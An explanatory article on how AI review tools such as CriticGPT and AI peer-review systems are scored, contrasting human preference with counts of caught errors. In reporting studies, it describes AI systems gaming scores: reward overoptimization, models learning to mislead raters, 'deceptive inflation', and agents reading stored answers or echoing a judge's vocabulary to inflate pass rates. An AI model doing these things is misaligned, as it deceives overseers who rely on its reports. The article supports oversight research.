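# Judging oversight assistants by human preference or by the errors they catch

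## What oversight assistants do and how they are scored

An oversight assistant is an AI tool that helps a person check a piece of work, usually by pointing out possible faults. The work may come from another AI system or a human, and it may be a computer program, a chatbot's answer or a scientific manuscript. The assistant returns a critique, a written list of the faults in the work, and the person decides what to do about them.

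Software companies, conference organisers and AI developers use oversight assistants on a large scale and need a way to tell which are good. They can ask people which critiques they prefer, or they can give an assistant work with known errors and count how many it finds. An assistant may score well on one measure and badly on the other, which matters because developers choose assistants by their scores and sometimes train them on those scores.

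Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI research organisation Transluce, brought the phrase "oversight assistant" into use in 2026 with the essay *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*. Schwettmann (2025) had presented similar tools as "oversight agents" in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work. Steinhardt was describing assistants that study an AI model and answer questions about it, such as whether it sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability) or exploits a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task. Steinhardt (2026) writes in *Oversight Foundation Models* that the assistant should then "report back to us in terms we can act on". Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* adds that a human should be able to rerun the evidence. Code reviewers and fact-checkers fit the general description equally well, and some of them are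 older than the phrase. A simpler name for all of these is "review tool".

### Why people need help

Part of the trouble is the volume of work to review. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year. Before the company used an AI reviewer on nearly all of its pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), 16% of them got substantive review comments; now 54% do. Science has a similar backlog. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) counted 17,051 submissions to three leading AI conferences in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025, and estimated almost 74,000 for 2026.

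OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became more subtle, and the people paid to rate its answers had more trouble spotting them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people from an online pool to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Working alone with web access, the raters were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the same sentences.

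The case for an assistant rests largely on the idea, explained in Steinhardt's essay, that confirming a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding one, which can take a long search. This is often true, but confirming a fault can also take a long time. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described reading comments from OpenAI's AI reviewer on code that Trębacz had written. Trębacz thought one comment was wrong and learned only after an hour's digging that it was right.

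### What an assistant receives and returns

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the assistant reads a question and an answer, then writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In one example, the question is a request for a function that opens files only inside a folder named "/safedir". The function in the answer checks whether the file's full path begins with those characters. The assistant points out that a file in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir_old", would also pass, and it recommends a more reliable check.

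That is a real security hole. The same critique also includes a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues concede that the critique overstates the severity of its other points. A nitpick is a true remark too minor to matter, while a false alarm, called a "hallucinated bug" in much of the literature, is a claimed fault that does not exist.

Deployed code reviewers add steps to this basic design. Anthropic's tool runs several AI agents on a pull request in parallel, has them verify their findings to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A sample listing in the tool's documentation, *Code Review*, labels one finding "Important" (refreshing a login token can collide with a logout and leave an old session active) and another "Nit" (a function returns zero without warning when its input is malformed). Each finding includes a file name and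 line number. The tool cannot approve the change, so a human does that.

The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The researchers could show raters all or only part of this.

Scientific review is the most recent large use. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, for under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its narrative to the correctness of its mathematics, then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no marks or recommendation.

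Oversight assistants can also help people rate model answers, and their critiques can shape the next model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. People compare several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An assistant can point out faults in the answers to the human rater. Developers can also use RLHF to train the assistant itself, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, the critic in the "/safedir" example. Raters rank the assistant's critiques and the assistant learns to write the kind that ranks high, so if raters like something other than caught errors, it will learn that too.

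### Four families of score

The cheapest way to score an assistant is to ask people to judge its critiques. A rater sees two or more critiques of the same work, without knowing who or what wrote them, and says which is better. An assistant's preference rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons its critiques win; McAleese and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Helpfulness surveys are a looser version in which people grade a single review on a scale. Neither method needs an answer key, so both can be used on work that nobody has fully checked.

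Preference scoring needs no answer key, which is also its weakness. If both critiques and the rater miss a bug, the preference rate does not change. A plausible false alarm can count in a critique's favour. Raters also tend to show length bias, scoring longer text higher even when its content is no better. McAleese and colleagues found that their raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, and agreed much more when the form described a known bug to look for. People can also find feedback helpful without finding it correct. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had tried Google's reviewing tool at two conferences. Over 90% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other found it mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

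Once a tool is in use, its operator can measure how users respond to it. The acceptance rate is the share of a tool's comments that lead the author to change the work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rate was 52.7% for OpenAI's reviewer inside the company, and that over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect. These figures come from people who know the code and have to keep working with it, unlike most paid raters. But the acceptance rate covers only the comments a tool makes, so it doesn't count the bugs the tool misses. Incompleteness was the most frequent problem in the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), where 54% of developers met it in at least half of cases.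 A low rate of "incorrect" marks is also hard to interpret without knowing how many findings the engineers investigated.

Counting the errors an assistant misses requires ground truth, a record made independently of the critique that shows which errors the work contains or whether it is correct. Ground truth can come from planted errors, which a researcher adds on purpose, or from natural errors discovered later. The share of known errors that an assistant finds is its catch rate, also called recall. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them and the worst found 30.

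A catch rate needs to be paired with another measure, usually precision (the share of a tool's claims that are correct), because a tool can raise its catch rate by flagging everything. Litvak could not compute precision because nobody had established how many of the best system's 512 comments on the ten papers were correct. Matching comments to the answer key is easier, and researchers commonly give this job to an AI judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater. But *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) points out that a comment that matches nothing in the key may still be correct, because the key may not list every vulnerability in a change.

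*CR-Bench* (2026), a test for code reviewers, deals with this by sorting comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. It uses "precision" in a stricter sense, bug hits divided by all comments, and adds a "usefulness rate" that counts valid suggestions as well:

$$\text{usefulness rate} = \frac{\text{bug hits} + \text{valid suggestions}}{\text{all comments}}$$

Its successor, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), keeps the usefulness rate and adds the share of known defects that at least one comment identifies. Such formulas cannot show whether the errors in the answer key resemble those in ordinary work. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of the planted-error test.

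A tool may find an error and still fail to convince the person reading. Assisted accuracy is how often a person reaches the correct verdict when using the assistant, and researchers compare it with the accuracy of people working alone. Steinhardt's essay proposes a score of this kind, based on whether the human can correctly answer probing questions about the system under study after a session with the assistant. Such trials take a lot of resources, since they need ground truth, a good number of participants and an unassisted group. Their average can also mislead, because a tool may raise accuracy overall while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong, as Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight*. This is called over-reliance, which means following an assistant when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. Researchers can detect it only if they split the results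 by whether the assistant was right. Verdicts are also a coarse measure, since someone who rejects a faulty program because of a false alarm has reached the correct verdict without finding the fault.

### Ten programs and two tools

Suppose a team has ten short programs, each with one known bug, and runs two review tools on all of them. Tool A is terse and makes 12 comments in total, while Tool B makes 30. The team checks every comment by hand, then asks a rater to choose between the two critiques of each program. The rater prefers B's critique six times and A's three times, and calls one a tie. These numbers are invented but not unusual.

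| | Comments | Known bugs caught | False alarms | Nitpicks | Precision | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 12 | 7 of 10 | 4 | 1 | 67% | 35% |
| Tool B | 30 | 5 of 10 | 6 | 19 | 80% | 65% |

Tool A catches more bugs and raises fewer false alarms, but Tool B has a higher preference rate. B also has higher precision, even with more false alarms, because its 19 nitpicks are true statements and count as correct. *CR-Bench* uses a stricter definition that credits only hits on the known bug, which lowers precision to 58% for A and 17% for B and puts A ahead. Either tool could have the higher usefulness rate, depending on whether the judge counts B's nitpicks as valid suggestions or as noise.

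One way to choose between the tools is to assign a value to each outcome. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment at the chance that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. If a caught bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes three minutes, a false alarm wastes another ten, and nitpicks are worth nothing, Tool A saves 344 minutes and Tool B saves 150. Each nitpick would have to be worth about eleven minutes for B to save more time than A. A rater who prefers B may value nitpicks that highly, or may have assumed that the longer list was the more careful one.

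The team cannot measure assisted accuracy with these ten programs, however many people it recruits, because every program has a bug. A participant who always answers "faulty" would score ten out of ten with either tool, or with none. The team would need to mix in correct programs, which would also let it measure how often each tool raises a false alarm.

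## Why a preferred review can miss more errors

A preference rate compares one tool with another and gives no information about how many errors either tool finds. Researchers who compare several tools often convert preference rates into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each tool gets a number R, and the chance that a rater prefers tool A's critique to tool B's depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

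$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

McAleese and colleagues fitted scores of this kind to their raters' choices. If raters prefer one tool to another with probability P, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(P/(1−P)) points. Their raters chose CriticGPT's critiques over human ones about 63% of the time, which gives a lead of about 92 points. Adding 1,000 points to every tool's score would change none of the predictions, so a group of excellent reviewers and a group of useless ones can have identical scores.

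The formula also puts every tool on a single scale, so if A leads B by 92 points and B leads C by 92, A must beat C 74% of the time. But real raters may prefer A to B because A is accurate, B to C because B is clear, and C to A because C is thorough.

To connect preference with caught errors, suppose that every program has one known bug and that an ideal rater checks everything. The rater picks the critique that caught the bug, and tosses a coin if both caught it or both missed it. If the tools' catch rates are p_A and p_B, then A's preference rate is

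$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

Even with this rater, a 63% preference rate is only enough to infer that A's catch rate is 26 percentage points higher. The two catch rates could be 96% and 70%, or 30% and 4%.

### When raters cannot check

In a new invented example, Tool A writes short critiques and catches 60% of bugs, while Tool B writes long ones and catches 45%. The two tools catch bugs independently of each other. A rater who can check the critiques behaves like the ideal rater above, but a rater who cannot check them picks the longer one.

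| Outcome | How often | Rater checks, splits ties | Rater checks, gives ties to the longer critique | Rater cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A catches the bug | 33% | A | A | B |
| Only B catches it | 18% | B | B | B |
| Both catch it | 27% | even split | B | B |
| Neither catches it | 22% | even split | B | B |
| **A's preference rate** | | **57.5%** | **33%** | **0%** |

If raters can check a share c of the comparisons, A's overall preference rate is 0.575 × c, so A wins a majority only if c is above about 87%. The better tool therefore loses even if raters can check six of every seven comparisons. The required share falls to 77% if the tools' catch rates differ by 30 points and rises to 95% if they differ by 5. Preference is therefore least reliable for choosing between tools of similar quality, which is probably the choice developers face most often.

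Ties matter just as much. They make up 49% of these comparisons, and if raters give them all to the longer critique, B wins 67% of the time even though the raters have checked everything. A wins a majority only if the longer critique gets less than about 65% of the ties. The problem is worse if the tools tend to find the same bugs. Suppose A catches everything that B catches, plus another 15% of the bugs. Then 85% of comparisons are ties. A rater who splits them evenly still prefers A 57.5% of the time, but a rater who gives them to the longer critique prefers B 85% of the time.

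This model assumes that raters who cannot check always choose the longer critique, which real raters don't do. If they choose it only 60% of the time, raters need to check 57% of comparisons, instead of 87%, for A to win as often as B. Instructions can also help. McAleese and colleagues told their raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and to mark down nitpicks. A rater who follows that advice might choose A in the ties where both tools caught the bug, which would raise A's share of wins to 60% even if B won all the ties where neither tool did.

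How often raters cannot check a critique is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the work. McAleese and colleagues warn that raters may struggle to confirm a critique's more obscure claims. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, but some tasks depended on code libraries they did not know.

### Why longer critiques do catch more

It would be a mistake to treat every preference for length as a bias. Suppose a critique makes n separate claims, and each has a 15% chance of naming the bug, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them names it is

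$$1 - 0.85^n$$

Suppose also that each claim has a 30% chance of being a false alarm. The number of false alarms then rises in proportion to n, while the catch rate levels off.

| Claims | Chance of catching the bug | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 73% | 2.4 |
| 16 | 93% | 4.8 |

A critique with eight claims has a catch rate 45 points higher than one with two, so a rater who can't check either critique has a decent reason to pick the longer one. But a ninth claim adds only 4 points and takes as much work to check as the first. McAleese and colleagues measured the same trade-off in CriticGPT. The right number of claims depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a false alarm, and a paid rater isn't affected by either.

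The calculation somewhat overstates the value of long critiques. A competent reviewer puts the most likely fault first, so later claims should each have less than a 15% chance of being correct. Claims from one tool also tend to share its blind spots, and eight versions of the same point catch no more errors than one.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate useful length from padding. They had GPT-4 compare chatbot answers and found that it preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. But an answer repeated three times lost to the original, and so did answers lengthened with broad, unrelated details. GPT-4 seems to have responded to the amount of information, which length roughly indicates. However, this was an AI judge comparing general answers, and padding may be harder to recognise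 in a critique, where every extra comment looks like another finding.

Length is good evidence when the critiques make claims of similar quality, as two critiques from the same tool might, but it can mislead when the tools differ. If Tool A reaches its 60% catch rate with two claims, each claim has about a 37% chance of naming the bug. If Tool B needs eight claims to reach 45%, each claim has about a 7% chance. A rater who has learned from experience that longer critiques catch more bugs will choose Tool B, even though Tool A catches more.

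### Errors that neither critique mentions

A false alarm appears in the review, so a rater can check it against the code and reject it, but to find a missed bug the rater would have to search the whole program. A side-by-side comparison solves part of this problem, because the rater can see when tool A names a bug that tool B missed. Bugs that both tools missed, which are 22% of the total in the model above, remain hidden.

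Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked language models to review the lists. The models detected wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, but they also objected to lists without errors. On lists that followed a simple rule, detection after subtracting those false alarms was 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9 points could have been chance.

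AI judges have the same weakness in medicine, even when they have all the information they need. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it. Each note had two versions, one correct and one with a single error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

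Rewording the question or taking several votes made little difference. The system caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Of the original eight designs, the best that could keep false alarms under 10% flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions. Listing the facts first still missed most of these notes, but it raised the share flagged to 24.6% in one version, with false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes, and to 36.9% in another, with false alarms on 6.2%.

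People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages. The physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, and missed the rest. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason not to assume that human raters miss omissions as often as AI judges do.

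### What happens when developers optimise the score

Training a tool on raters' preferences, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, can widen the gap between how much raters like its reviews and how many errors those reviews catch. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of this. A model can produce three outputs. Two are ordinary, each appearing 49% of the time, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the scoring system overvalues. The system scores the three outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, in that order. It ranks the two ordinary outputs correctly, so a developer who tried it on a few cases would probably trust it.

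Suppose the developer now draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. With these numbers, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the best of four. It falls to 0.47 for the best of a hundred, because 87% of batches that size contain the rare bad output, which always scores highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for the human raters and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

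$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's usual ones. The parameter α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how fast the improvement runs out. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them further before quality fell.

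Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate why quality falls. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that rule, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. Length and quality may also go together only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields long answers that are no more informative. Under the assumptions of their model, simple noise in the scores makes quality rise more slowly than the score but never makes it fall.

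*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in the share of maths problems that a model gets right, so the pattern also occurs outside experiments in which one model stands in for the truth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the same research allows for other curves, including steady improvement, and that an imperfect score does not always lead to a decline. For example, a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them perfectly. The effect depends on whether the score's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects. A preference for long critiques is such an error, because a model can easily write more.

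The gain from collecting more ratings grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest achievable gain by about 41%.

Collecting more ratings also brings the reward model closer only to the raters' judgments, so it doesn't help with bugs that the raters miss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied it directly by training models on signals of human approval and comparing that approval with correctness.

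In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the second gap mathematically, for raters who see only part of what a system did. They assume that training succeeds completely, so the system does whatever looks best to the rater. They prove that if this differs from what is actually best, the system must show at least one of two faults. It may look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. Their examples are a software installer that hides its error messages and one that fills the screen with needlessly detailed logs. The equivalents in a review tool would be a critique that sounds thorough but misses the main bug, and one that buries a correct finding under a dozen nitpicks.

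Something similar has happened to a review tool in commercial use, though an AI judge scored it instead of human raters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems that review contracts, legal compliance and code. An automatic optimiser repeatedly rewrote their instructions to raise their scores. One rewrite led the tool to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the tool's precision in identifying defects.

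Goodhart's law also applies to answer keys. In the same report, some agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, though their true rate was 68%. In another case, a label in the key was wrong, and the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match it. A catch rate is a safer target than a preference rate only if the tool has no access to the key and the key is correct.

### When preference is a sound proxy

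Raters' preferences best reflect how many errors a tool catches when raters can check its claims. They can quickly test a comment that names a line and gives an input that makes the program fail. They may also give credit for a comment that the error handling "could be more robust", even though it is nearly impossible to refute. In the rater model, specific claims increase the share of comparisons that raters can check, which helps them recognize when the shorter tool is better.

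Raters also need a reference list of the errors in the work, so that they can find omissions by checking whether the review mentions each one. Similar lists of facts helped the judges of clinical notes. McAleese and colleagues showed their raters a description of the known bug for this reason. Raters will still overlook omitted errors that aren't on the list.

Expertise and time matter because some claims are hard to check even when they are specific. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues spent a median of about fifty minutes on each and could run the code. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three to ten minutes. Trębacz needed an hour to confirm a single comment, so neither amount of time would have been enough.

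How hard a developer optimises the score also matters. Raters' preferences may be good enough for choosing between two finished tools but still be a poor training target. The flawed score in the three-output example likewise improved quality with four draws but ruined it with a hundred. A developer who trains on preference therefore needs to keep measuring the catch rate separately, on errors not used in training.

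Even with all of this in place, raters can still favor the longer critique when two are tied. A simple precaution is to ask them about the known bug and about overall quality in separate questions. McAleese and colleagues first asked raters whether the critique had pointed out the known bug, and asked how good it was overall only at the end of the form.

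## Experiments that train AI critics on human ratings

CriticGPT's closest predecessor was a model that criticised summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3-style language models on short stories, Wikipedia articles and news. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary meant to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is actually set in a video game, because the king is the main character of Minecraft.

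The critic learned to imitate critiques written by paid labellers. Labellers also judged whether individual model-written critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict their verdicts. Saunders and colleagues called the predicted chance of a favourable verdict the helpfulness score. They used it to show people the highest-scoring critiques first, but they did not train the critic to maximise it. People rated larger models' critiques helpful more often, though even the best model did much worse than human critics.

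### The misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. Labellers read a summary of a long passage and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any with a click. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone, and gave lower marks (an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

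Bad advice could have produced these numbers too, because a labeller who accepts a false criticism of a good summary reports one more flaw and gives a lower mark. To rule this out, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to describe the flaw separately. Other labellers then reviewed the summaries, and the summaries' writers checked whether the reviewers had found the intended flaw.

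Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with assistance, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The writers also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. The valid share was 71% with assistance and 73% without, so the critic did not make people noticeably less careful. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms overall, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

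This is decent evidence that the critiques helped people notice real flaws, but the task was easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. Even with help, reviewers missed the intended flaw more than half the time. Most of the additional flaws they found across the experiment were minor, though they also found more serious ones.

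Saunders and colleagues also tried tasks such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetising words, where a program could check every critique. Larger models were generally better critics here too, but the pattern was less consistent than with human ratings of summaries. In another test, models could often recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. People rating critiques for helpfulness cannot detect this problem, because they see only the flaws that the model described.

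### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues did not know whether their results would hold for critics trained by reinforcement learning. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained such critics, using models from the GPT-4 family and code instead of summaries. Most of the code came from ChatGPT's answers to requests in OpenAI's training data.

OpenAI began by paying contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They also ran an existing AI critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

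The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from AI models and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a seven-point scale:

- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How concise was it?
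- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than other people did, but sometimes admitted that a model had written a better critique.

OpenAI trained the reward model to predict only the answer to the last question, so CriticGPT learned from human preference and not from a count of caught bugs. But most of the raters were unusually well informed, because they had planted the bug themselves and had just answered a question about whether each critique found it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on preferences like these than for training on ordinary preference ratings.

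The last step was a search that OpenAI ran whenever CriticGPT reviewed a piece of code. The search forces the model to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It generates four possible continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another comment from each. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda h$$

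Here r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique highlights, and λ is the bonus for each highlight. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward of 1.0, and another has four highlights and a reward of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1, the first critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the second scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. Developers can therefore adjust the length of critiques by changing λ, without retraining the model. The standard version of CriticGPT highlights four passages on average.

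OpenAI needed this bonus because its training had made the critic more cautious. Without the search, CriticGPT raised fewer spurious problems than ChatGPT, but it could also be less thorough on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to training it with less computing power. OpenAI told its raters to favour concise critiques and mark down nitpicks, and the trained critic wrote shorter critiques, so training on human preference does not always produce longer ones.

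### What raters preferred and what CriticGPT caught

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of code, one with planted bugs that they had kept out of training and one with naturally occurring bugs that earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's answers.

On the planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of these bugs than ChatGPT did, and substantially more than contractors did. McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching its catch rate with a larger ChatGPT would take about 30 times the pretraining computing power. CriticGPT was therefore the better reviewer by both human preference and bugs caught.

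On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones only 62.8% of the time. This is partly because a person had already found every bug in the set, so it left out the ones people tend to miss. These bugs were also less severe on average, and CriticGPT had trained mostly on examples with planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write critiques with CriticGPT's help. The contractors started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often.

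| Who wrote the critique | Preference rate against contractors alone | Coverage of serious problems | Nitpicks and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | – | Lowest | Fewest |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | 60.4% | Similar to CriticGPT | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher than contractors alone | Most |

The assisted contractors' critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's, with fewer false alarms and nitpicks. But their preference rate was no higher (the 2.4-point difference is within the margin of error), which suggests that raters didn't give much weight to false alarms. The comparison is indirect, because both rates are against contractors working alone. Still, the separate questions about nitpicks and fake problems showed an improvement that the overall rating did not, which is a good reason to report them separately.

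OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This appears to restate the 60.4% rate at which raters preferred the assisted critiques as a claim about performance. Assisted contractors did write more thorough critiques overall, but the figure does not mean that they found more bugs in 60% of cases.

One CriticGPT review shows why false alarms can be hard to penalise. CriticGPT objected to the name under which a short encryption program imported a code library. It also objected that the program ignored a tag used to check whether the message had been altered. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but do not say which. A rater without some knowledge of cryptography would probably find both objections plausible.

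### How much longer the model critiques were

Model critiques were much longer than human ones, at least in the training data. On code with planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues report that model critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or pieces of words), about two and a half times the human average of 126. The ratio was similar among the longest critiques, with 5% of model critiques exceeding 704 tokens and 5% of human critiques exceeding 284.

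This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in ordinary reviewing. The token totals imply three model critiques for every human one, the same ratio as in the training comparisons, so the human critiques counted are almost certainly the descriptions that contractors wrote of bugs they had planted themselves. These contractors already knew where the bug was, so they had no need to discuss the rest of the program.

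But contractors also made fewer comments than the models when they reviewed code without knowing where the bug was. McAleese and colleagues consider this the main reason contractors caught fewer bugs, ahead of their unfamiliarity with some code libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. Longer critiques tend to catch more bugs, so raters could have preferred CriticGPT's long critiques because they revealed more bugs, because they looked thorough, or both. This experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the human and model critiques differed in many other ways.

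### Why the planted bugs mattered

Raters agreed much more about whether a critique had found the known bug than about its other qualities, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They also often disagreed on the overall ratings, which makes those ratings a noisy training signal, but human counts of false alarms are noisy too.

McAleese and colleagues tested how much the planted bugs contributed by training critics only on ratings of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, probably because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for, so the reward model learned less from their choices. This is the study's most direct evidence that known errors improve preference training. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 scored these critics using a version of the raters' form, and no human raters confirmed the result.

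A second comparison gives some support. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT on its usual data, with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT made more accurate claims than this version and found more of the naturally occurring bugs, even without the search. This evidence does come from human raters, but the two models' training data differed in more than the presence of planted bugs.

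McAleese and colleagues report that training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Contractors tend to plant certain kinds of bug, so a critic trained on their work will look for those kinds. Without the search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. A developer who measured only the catch rate on planted bugs would therefore overestimate how much the critic had improved.

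### When people used the critiques to judge an answer

A critique can point out a real bug without helping someone decide whether a program works. McAleese and colleagues tested this with difficult programming-competition problems. They paired a program that passed all the tests with one that failed, showed contractors an AI critique of each, and asked which program was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code.

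The critiques did not significantly improve their choices, but the test was very hard on the critics. The researchers had to sample many answers to find correct solutions to problems hard enough to challenge people, while the critic got only one attempt at each program. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search. The success on planted bugs did not carry over to these problems, but CriticGPT might not have failed with the search and more attempts.

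McAleese and colleagues got a more encouraging result on ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that a human rater had marked "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

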